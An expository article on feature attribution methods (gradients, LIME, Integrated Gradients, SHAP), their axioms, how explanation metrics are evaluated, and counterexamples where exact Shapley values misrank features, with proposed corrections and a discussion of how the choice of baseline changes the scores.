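# Feature attribution scores and explanation metrics: how methods with sound theory can mislead

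## Attribution scores and the metrics that grade them

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, meant to measure how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. A feature may be an applicant's income, a word in a film review or a pixel in an X-ray. Attributions are among the main tools of explainable artificial intelligence, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis among the settings where researchers have relied on them.

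A bank might refuse a loan after its model uses the applicant's income, existing debt and credit score to estimate a 30 per cent probability of default, compared with 12 per cent for the average applicant. An attribution for this prediction might assign +11 percentage points to debt, +9 to credit score and −2 to income. These scores add up to the 18-point difference from the average, with debt contributing most and income slightly lowering the applicant's estimated risk. A reader will probably infer more from them, for instance that a better credit score would have secured the loan, but the arithmetic alone does not support that conclusion.

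People use the phrase "explainability metric" for two things. One is a score that explains a model, such as the 11 points for debt. The other is an evaluation metric, which grades the whole list of scores, for example by measuring how far the model's output falls when someone deletes the top-ranked features. If the bank announces that its explanations score 0.8 on some benchmark, it is reporting a grade, and the applicant learns nothing about her debt from it. Either kind of score can be wrong, and a badly designed evaluation metric can give a misleading attribution a high grade.

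### Four ways to compute an attribution

Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for an input with $d$ features, and $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$. The simplest of the four methods here is the gradient,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ moves by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image to which a classifier's output for a given class is most sensitive. The gradient is cheap. As *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, one or a few passes through the network yield the values for all features at once, whereas altering the features one by one takes at least $d$ runs. A common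 variant, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, much as an analyst debugging a linear regression looks at coefficient times value.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by switching some of its parts off (deleting words, greying out patches of an image), runs the model on each copy and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results. It picks the $g$ that minimises

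$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated models; the coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

A gradient describes the model at one point only, and this causes trouble wherever the model levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example that amounts to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$: the output climbs with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays flat. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output goes from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only thing that could have moved it. Yet the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, requires a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as an all-black image, and adds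 up the gradients met on the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

$\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so the integral is the average slope along the path, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$. In the flat example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. The feature changes by 2, so $x$ receives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The choice of baseline affects the result, sometimes heavily.

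The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a joint payoff among players. The features take the place of the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features and $S$ a subset of it, and let $v(S)$, the value function, be what the model's output counts as when only the features in $S$ are known. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

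The bracket is the difference feature $i$ makes when it joins the features in $S$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and ! denotes a factorial. The fraction is the probability that, if the features are added in random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A Shapley value is therefore the average difference a feature makes when it is added, over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this formula, defining $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. Other definitions of $v$ are also used and give different scores. Exact computation requires $2^d$ values of $v$, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP software mostly approximates the scores. One approximation, Kernel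 SHAP, is LIME's regression with a particular set of weights. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with these weights, the regression coefficients are Shapley values.

### The axioms

What set Integrated Gradients and Shapley values apart from earlier methods was a short list of properties, or axioms, that their proponents could prove.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction at the baseline. With a single baseline input, $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$. The 18 points in the loan case are an instance.
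- Linearity: if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, each feature's attribution is the one it would receive from its own function alone.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the model, and that have equal values in the input and in the baseline, receive equal attributions.
- Zero for a feature that never matters: if no change to a feature can ever change the output, its attribution is zero. The literature often calls this "dummy".

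The wording of linearity above comes from Bilodeau and colleagues. Sundararajan and colleagues state a broader version, in which the attributions for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of the two models' attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates the broader version with ensembles, where a user would want the explanation of the combined output to be the weighted sum of the individual models' explanations. For Shapley values, the theorems concern the value function $v$, and whether a property also holds for the model $f$ depends on how $v$ is defined.

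Shapley proved in 1953 that only one division rule satisfies all four properties, if linearity is taken in the broad sense. The argument starts with a game whose payoff is 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ never affect the payoff, so they get nothing. The members of $T$ are interchangeable and must share the whole payoff, so each gets $1/|T|$. Every other game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its division too. Lundberg and Lee applied the result to machine learning with a slightly different set of axioms, and concluded that additive methods not based on Shapley values must violate at least one of them.

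The corresponding theorem for Integrated Gradients concerns methods that add up gradients along a path from baseline to input. All of them satisfy completeness, linearity and the zero rule, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that only the straight line also preserves symmetry. They also require implementation invariance, which *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes as giving the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same mathematical function, whatever their internal wiring. Some well-known competitors, including DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not meet this requirement.

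### A model on which the methods agree

Let $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + 2x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 5 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

Gradient times input gives $3 \times 1 = 3$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 = 2$ for $x_2$. For Integrated Gradients, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is 3 everywhere on the line, so its average is 3. Multiplying by the distance of 1 gives an attribution of 3, and the same steps give 2 for $x_2$. For the Shapley value, we set absent features to their baseline value of zero, so $v$ is 0 with no features, 3 with $x_1$ alone, 2 with $x_2$ alone and 5 with both. Feature $x_1$ adds 3 if it is added first and $5 - 2 = 3$ if it is added second, so its average is 3. Feature $x_2$ adds 2 in either order. LIME gives the same scores if its penalty allows both features, because a linear fit to a linear function recovers the function.

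In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and several related methods all coincide on a linear model with a zero baseline. They found similar agreement on a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, where every method they tried gave equivalent results. They inferred that each word contributed to the output more or less independently of its context. People who learn the methods on cases like these come to expect agreement, and to suspect a fault when two respectable methods give different rankings.

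The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) shows that completeness, the zero rule and linearity together allow only one answer on a linear model. In the example, the model $3x_1$ by itself ignores $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets zero and completeness assigns the full change of 3 to $x_1$. The same reasoning assigns 2 to $x_2$ in the model $2x_2$, and linearity adds the two results together. Any method with these three properties must therefore return 3 and 2, so agreement among such methods is not an independent check. When the model is nonlinear, the derivation leaves a remainder that the axioms do not determine in this way, and methods can differ in how they attribute it.

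### What "theoretically sound" covers

Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value disagree. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, such as a credit limit set to the lower of two caps, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value, with absent features set to zero, gives each feature one half, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, and both methods also satisfy the other three axioms, so the four axioms together do not determine how the features rank. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective.

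Readers can also mistake a score of zero for proof that a feature never matters. The axioms guarantee only the converse, that a feature that never matters scores zero. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models shows the difference. If $f(x) = \sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and the features are independent, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its distance from the average. An applicant whose income is exactly average therefore gets a zero for income, even if the weight $w_j$ is large and a higher income would have helped her a lot.

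Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between contribution and response with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ is 100,000 dollars and $x_2$ is 1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. The contributions to the total are 105,000 and 10,000 (the paper misprints the second as 1,000), so most of the capital came from the first. Both rankings are correct, but their orders are opposite, so an investor who confused them would make the wrong decision even with a model this simple.

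A proof that a method satisfies the axioms therefore guarantees that the shares add up to the right total, that interchangeable features get equal shares, and that idle features get none. It does not establish that a share means what a given user wants to know. The loan applicant mainly wants to know whether raising her credit score would change the decision, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a positive attribution does not in general imply that increasing the feature increases the output. They list linear models, which most textbook examples use, among the special settings where inference from attributions is reliable. Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a heatmap should come with a statement of the ones behind it.

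### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

If axioms do not settle whether an attribution is good, researchers have to test it, which first requires defining "good." Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does on a given input, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge acts on a false belief about why the model produced its score, which may be the worst possible outcome. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the SHAP paper among works that conflate the two ideas. In that paper, Lundberg and Lee do report better agreement with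 human intuition, measured in user studies, which is evidence of plausibility.

Conversely, an explanation can look absurd but be right about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words have nothing to do with religion, but "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader who graded explanations by how sensible they looked would have marked this one down and missed the flaw it exposed in the data.

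Testing whether people work better with explanations also doesn't show whether the explanations reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting reflects nothing about how the model reached its output.

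Faithfulness is hard to grade directly because, while a classifier has a test set with correct labels, there is usually no list of true contributions for a trained neural network. Taimeskhanov and Garreau observe that researchers have not even agreed on what a correct explanation would be. Human annotators cannot supply the missing labels. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and that human labels record what the model ought to use. Some image evaluations rely on similar human judgments, measuring how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this, citing a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf. A classifier may well use the leaf, but this measure gives a lower score to an attribution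 that shows it.

Judging heatmaps by eye has the same bias, as an example from Ancona and colleagues shows. For a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high attributions to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which looks like the right clue. A cruder method, which blanks out one pixel at a time, did not. But when they removed pixels in order of attribution, the cruder method's choices changed the output faster at first, and Integrated Gradients overtook it only after about 20 pixels. They interpret this to mean that blanking single pixels better captures the effect of each pixel in isolation, while Integrated Gradients better captures the combined effect of many pixels.

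Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because, with every empirical test they could think of, a bad result could have come from the altered data, the model, or the attribution method. Evaluators who still use empirical tests need a substitute for the true answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that the substitutes in use rest on three assumptions. The first is that models with identical predictions reason identically, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike, so their explanations should also be alike. The third is that some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, which is the basis for tests that delete the highest-scoring parts and measure the change in output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse any of the three, and the $\min$ example above violates the independence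 that deletion tests assume.

They also think faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a particular model, task or region of the inputs, rather than as a choice between faithful and unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge, and many papers had done this for one method after another. If faithfulness were judged by degree, a method might be considered faithful enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions.

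## When exact Shapley values contradict the model's logic

SHAP scores can be odd even when they are computed exactly, so the software's approximation isn't always to blame. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe a model with two features and four possible inputs, small enough to compute the exact values by hand. The feature that determines the prediction scores zero. They attribute this to the value function that SHAP uses.

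### A tree with two features

Each feature is either 0 or 1. If $x_1 = 1$, the model outputs 1, whatever $x_2$ is. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $-1/2$ when $x_2 = 0$ and $3/2$ when $x_2 = 1$. For example, the output could be the interest rate on a savings account, in per cent. Fixed-rate accounts ($x_1 = 1$) pay 1 per cent, while the others pay 1.5 per cent when market rates are high ($x_2 = 1$) and charge the saver 0.5 per cent when they are low ($x_2 = 0$). The input to explain is $(1, 1)$, a fixed-rate account when market rates are high. It pays 1 per cent, and the natural explanation is that its rate is fixed.

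As in SHAP, $v(S)$ is the average output given the features in $S$, and all four inputs count as equally likely.

| Known features | Inputs that fit | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | $(-1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4$ |
| $x_1 = 1$ | $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ | $1$ |
| $x_2 = 1$ | $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ | $(3/2 + 1)/2 = 5/4$ |
| both | $(1,1)$ | $1$ |

If $x_1$ comes first, the average rises from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of $+1/4$. If it comes after $x_2$, the average falls from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of $-1/4$. The two cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0. Feature $x_2$ contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it scores 1/4.

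These scores satisfy the axioms. They sum to 1/4, the gap between the prediction and the average, as completeness requires. The zero rule does not apply to $x_2$, because market rates change what the variable accounts pay. Conditional and interventional averaging, two ways of filling in unknown features, give the same scores here because the features are independent. Yet the scores attribute the account's whole advantage over the average to market rates, which cannot affect that account.

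A saver who knows nothing about an account expects 0.75 per cent interest, and learning that the rate is fixed raises her expectation to 1 per cent. If she already knows that market rates are high, she expects 1.25 per cent, and learning that the rate is fixed lowers her expectation to 1 per cent. The Shapley value averages the rise and the fall, which cancel because both are 0.25 percentage points.

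The account in question is not a variable account, but both starting expectations depend on what the variable accounts pay. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a general version in which the output is $1 - 6\alpha$ at $(0,0)$, $1 + 2\alpha$ at $(0,1)$ and 1 elsewhere. The savings tree has $\alpha = 1/4$. For every $\alpha$, the contributions of $x_1$ are $+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, so $x_1$ scores 0, while $x_2$ scores $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha = 100$ changes the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ to $-599$ and $201$ and gives $x_2$ a score of 100. Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives $x_2$ a score of $-1$. The instance, its prediction and the branch that produces the prediction stay the same throughout. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) attributes the problem in general to regions of the input space that have no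 bearing on the prediction but still shift the averages.

An exact zero requires an exact balance, which might make the example look like a curiosity. A wrong ranking is much easier to produce. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, derive the scores for any tree of this shape. If the output is $a$ whenever $x_1 = 1$, $b$ at $(0,1)$ and $c$ at $(0,0)$, then

$$\phi_1 = \frac{4a - 3b - c}{8}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b - c}{8}.$$

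Therefore, $x_2$ has a larger absolute Shapley value than $x_1$ whenever $a$ lies between $b$ and the midpoint of $b$ and $c$. For the savings accounts, any fixed rate between 0.5 and 1.5 per cent would rank below market rates as the reason for its own payout.

### Relevant and irrelevant features

The critics use a definition from logic to claim that $x_1$ is the feature that matters. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose present values guarantee that the output stays the same, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would lose this guarantee. If the output is a number, the user chooses how close two outputs must be to count as the same. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and otherwise irrelevant. In the savings tree, the only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, so $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is irrelevant.

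Relevance can also be defined by what would change the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva show that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features that can be altered to change the output, so changing the output never requires altering an irrelevant feature.

Huang and Marques-Silva examined a published nine-feature decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. One possible input is a rural patient over the age of five with no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). The prediction for this patient has two abductive explanations, age with rural zone and age with the absence of vomiting, and either set of features is enough to determine the prediction. The exact Shapley values are 0.357 for age, 0.045 each for zone and vomiting, and −0.143 for petechiae. Petechiae are irrelevant to this prediction, but their score is about three times the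 size of the scores for zone and vomiting.

### From one tree to other models

The early examples were small Boolean classifiers, models whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, which the critics had found by brute-force search. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved that larger models can have the same fault, by constructing misleading classifiers for any number of features above two or three. Létoffé and colleagues (2024) proved that, for any number of features from four upwards, there is a Boolean classifier and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. They also proved that, for any even number of features from four upwards, a relevant feature can score exactly zero while an irrelevant feature does not. Swapping the classifier's two classes preserves the fault, so it can occur with either prediction.

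For regression models, which output a number on a continuous scale, the same paper gives a function of two real-valued features, each between $-1/2$ and $3/2$. When $x_1$ is at least 1/2, the output is $x_1$. Otherwise, the output is $x_2 + 1$ when $x_2$ is at least 1/2 and $x_2 - 2$ when $x_2$ is smaller. At the input $(1, 1)$, the subset averages are 1/2 with neither feature known, 1 with only $x_1$ known, 3/2 with only $x_2$ known and 1 with both known. The Shapley value is therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$, even though the output equals $x_1$ everywhere near this input.

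That function jumps at $x_1 = 1/2$, but the same problem can occur without a jump. Létoffé and colleagues constructed a Lipschitz-continuous model, one whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Researchers value this property because it limits how much a small disturbance can alter a prediction. The model joins four pieces so that its subset averages match those of the general tree above, and its scores at $(1, 1)$ are again 0 and $\alpha$. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the joins to make the function differentiable any number of times.

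The continuous model is a weaker counterexample than the tree because its output is independent of $x_2$ only when $x_1$ equals exactly 1. With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $x_1 = 0.9$, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. Giving $x_2$ some credit is therefore easier to defend in this model than in the tree, where changing $x_2$ has no effect as long as the account keeps its fixed rate.

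All these proofs assume that the features are independent and that every value is equally likely. They show that misleading cases exist, but not how common they are. Huang and Marques-Silva tested classifiers that they had not designed for the purpose and counted the inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of 768 inputs (19.7 per cent) in the meningitis tree and 82 of 486 (about 17 per cent) in a textbook tree that sorts ripe from unripe fruit. They then built five decision diagrams (classifiers in the form of branching graphs) from public datasets. The share ranged from 11.5 per cent of the inputs tested to 33.3 per cent, the highest being for a set of post-operative patient records.

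The 768 and 486 inputs are all the combinations of values that the two trees' features allow, so a combination no doctor will ever see counts as much as a common one. An input also counts as faulty if an irrelevant feature outranks even one relevant feature. For the meningitis patient above, age still ranks first by a wide margin. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how often an irrelevant feature ranks first in these classifiers. Even so, the fault occurs in a tenth to a third of the inputs, which is too often to dismiss as an artefact of contrived examples.

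### Whether the mismatch refutes anything

The main objection to this work is that relevance and average contribution are different quantities, so a mismatch between them refutes neither. Relevance concerns which features are enough to guarantee the output, while a Shapley value computed from averages measures how far learning a feature's value moves the expected output. On that reading, the odd score for petechiae makes sense. Elsewhere in the same tree, the presence of petechiae is enough by itself to produce the prediction this patient received. Their absence therefore makes that prediction less likely on average, so the score is negative even though the patient's age and zone already determine the prediction.

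Huang and Marques-Silva list this objection among the criticisms of their work and reject it. They point out that the same classifier can give a score of zero to a crucial feature and its largest score to a feature that is useless for keeping or changing the prediction. They write that it would "mystify" them if the scores had some meaning under which this did not mislead people. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose 2010 paper helped bring Shapley values into machine learning. In it, Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would receive a contribution of zero, and that the contributions would reflect any effect the features might have. Huang and Marques-Silva concede that the paper has no formal definition of "influence" or "effect", but argue that the promise fails on any ordinary meaning of the words.

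The reply's appeal to mystification is its weaker argument, because the scores have an exact meaning, the average change in the expected output, and the savings tree will not mislead a reader who interprets them that way. The argument from the 2010 promise is much stronger. Market rates have no influence, in any ordinary sense of the word, on what a fixed-rate account pays, yet they receive all the credit. Someone who uses SHAP to find out which features decided a case relies on that ordinary sense.

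Huang and Marques-Silva go further and argue that a single counterexample is enough to show that a theory is unsound. Their counterexample refutes the assumption that a division satisfying Shapley's axioms must also rank features by their importance to the decision. Shapley's theorem still holds, because it concerns how to divide a total under a given value function, not whether a set of features determines a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva observe that nobody has proved that Shapley values capture any property specific to explanation, although they allow that such properties may be hard to define.

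Relevance also has limits as a standard, because it is yes-or-no and a feature can qualify by appearing in a single roundabout explanation. For another input to the meningitis tree, the presence of petechiae determines the prediction by itself. The patient's zone still counts as relevant, because it completes a four-feature explanation with age, seizures and headache. The zone's exact Shapley value is zero. Huang and Marques-Silva treat this as a failure of the score, but a doctor who already knew about the petechiae would lose little by ignoring the zone.

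He and Shaposhnik (2025), whom Létoffé and colleagues quote, defend SHAP on practical grounds. They acknowledge the reported limitations but point to its demonstrated effectiveness and to discoveries in leading journals that drew on it. Létoffé and colleagues answer that popularity cannot establish rigour, and call for researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions they have drawn with SHAP. Neither argument fully supports its conclusion. A successful discovery does not show that a particular ranking was right, and we cannot estimate how many published rankings were wrong from fault rates in seven small classifiers. The call for reassessment is most persuasive where a paper took a high SHAP score as evidence that a feature had determined individual predictions.

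### Corrected scores

The critics do not propose to abandon Shapley values. Marques-Silva and colleagues attribute the faults entirely to the value function, so they keep Shapley's formula and replace the average output with a test of sufficiency:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A feature now gets credit only when adding it turns an insufficient set of features into a sufficient one. Shapley and Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure voting power, where a voter's score depends on how often she turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

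In the savings tree, $v$ is 1 for every set that contains $x_1$ and 0 for the others. Feature $x_1$ therefore contributes 1 in both orders and scores 1, and $x_2$ scores 0. For the meningitis patient, a set is sufficient if it contains age and at least one of zone and vomiting. Age completes such a set in the four of six orders of these three features where it doesn't come first, so it scores 2/3. Zone completes one only in the order age, zone, vomiting, so it scores 1/6. Vomiting also scores 1/6, by the same reasoning, and petechiae score 0.

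Létoffé and colleagues list the properties that the scores gain from this change. A feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant. The scores no longer require numerical outputs, so they also suit classes such as types of disease, which have no natural order and no meaningful average. They also don't depend on the exact values of the outputs that caused the trouble. In the savings tree, replacing $-1/2$ and $3/2$ with any other values that differ from 1 leaves the scores unchanged.

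Because of that insensitivity, corrected scores do not show how far each feature moved the estimate, even when they correctly identify which features settled the outcome. They are never negative, and they add up to 1 rather than to the difference between the prediction and the average, so they could not reproduce the +11 points for debt and −2 for income in the loan example.

Nobody has found an exact algorithm for these scores whose running time stays manageable as the number of features grows, although such algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores on some families of models. The critics' tool, nuSHAP, therefore estimates the scores. It draws random orders of the features, adds the features one at a time and records which one makes the set sufficient. In their experiments, Marques-Silva and colleagues bounded the error at 0.0015 with a probability of 98.5 per cent.

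Those bounds concern only the sampling of orders. Each step also requires a check that a set of features guarantees the prediction, which is quick for some simple classifiers but impractical for complex ones. For complex classifiers, nuSHAP checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data. A set passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features receives the same prediction. Every set that guarantees the prediction passes, but other sets can also pass if the sample contains no counterexample. Marques-Silva and colleagues accept that such explanations are accurate to the data and not necessarily to the model. A relevant feature can also receive an estimate of zero. With real-valued features, the result also depends on how close two values must be to count as a match, which the user decides.

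The developers compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same inputs that SHAP had sampled, then measured the overlap between the two rankings, mainly among the top five features, on a scale from 0 to 1. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation", which fits MNIST, where the mean overlap was 0.0, but not the iris flower dataset, where it was 0.84. On the adult dataset, the mean was between 0.31 and 0.37, depending on whether they ranked the SHAP scores with or without their signs, and the overlap for individual inputs ranged from almost none to almost complete. Running times were comparable overall. On MNIST, nuSHAP took 49 seconds on average and SHAP took 281, while on iris nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds and SHAP almost none.

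The developers ran all of these comparisons themselves, and a low overlap does not show which ranking is better, since the two tools measure different things by design. Both tools also estimated their scores on the larger datasets, so some of the disagreement may come from estimation error rather than the value function.

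## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

An attribution always compares the input with a baseline. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until someone specifies what the input should be instead. The axioms don't specify this baseline. In the earlier linear model $3x_1 + 2x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$, the scores are 3 and 2 from the baseline $(0, 0)$. From the baseline $(1, 0)$, they are 0 and 2, because $x_1$ is already at its baseline value and contributes nothing to the change. The two baselines rank the features in opposite orders, yet both sets of scores satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the zero rule.

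### Two ways to fill in an unknown feature

For Shapley values, the comparison enters through the value function, which has to put something in the place of the unknown features. Conditional averaging uses

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S],$$

the model's average output over the cases that share the known values. Interventional averaging uses

$$v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. It holds the known features at their values and draws the others from the whole dataset, whatever the known values are. Suppose a loan model uses income and rent, and we know so far only that the applicant's income is high. Conditional averaging fills in the rents that high earners pay, while interventional averaging fills in the rents of all applicants. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent, as they were in the savings tree.

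SHAP software has used both conditional and interventional averages. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages, but Kernel SHAP assumes independent features to make the computation manageable, so it computes interventional values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list this mismatch for several methods. They class the original TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models, as conditional. Reporting "SHAP values" without naming the algorithm may therefore leave the reader unsure which kind of average produced them.

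### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues use an example with two features to show how much the two averages can differ. Each feature is 0 or 1 with probability one half, and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ in the data. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

| Known features | Conditional average | Interventional average |
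|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The averages differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Conditional averaging uses only the cases with $x_2 = 1$, where $x_1$ is also 1, so the average output is 1. Interventional averaging draws $x_1$ from the whole dataset, so the average output is 1/2.

With interventional averages, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the scores are 1/2 and 0. With conditional averages, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1/4, even though the model does not use $x_2$.

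The zero rule does not prevent this, because it applies to the value function, and learning $x_2$ raises the conditional average from 1/2 to 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes in 442 patients from ten features. The model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional averaging still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They warn that this could mislead a fairness audit, because a feature the model is banned from using could receive a large score even if the model complies with the ban.

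In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the same behaviour can be useful. They predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people with a linear model that did not include body mass index. Conditional averaging still gave body mass index some of the credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. They argue that if the omitted feature were race, such a score could reveal that a model relies on race through its correlates. But an auditor could not tell from the score alone whether the model uses the feature itself or only something correlated with it. In the copied-feature example, the models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ all have conditional scores of 1/4 for each feature.

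### Inputs that never occur

Interventional averaging does distinguish those three models, but it has to run them on impossible inputs. To average over $x_2$ while holding $x_1$ at 1, it evaluates the model at $(1, 0)$, which never occurs in the data. This is harmless for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. But a second model could give the same outputs except at $(1, 0)$, where it outputs 5. The two models agree on every real case, but the interventional average with $x_1$ known rises from 1 to $(5 + 1)/2 = 3$. The other three averages do not change. The interventional scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore change from 1/2 and 0 to 3/2 and −1, while the conditional scores remain 1/4 each.

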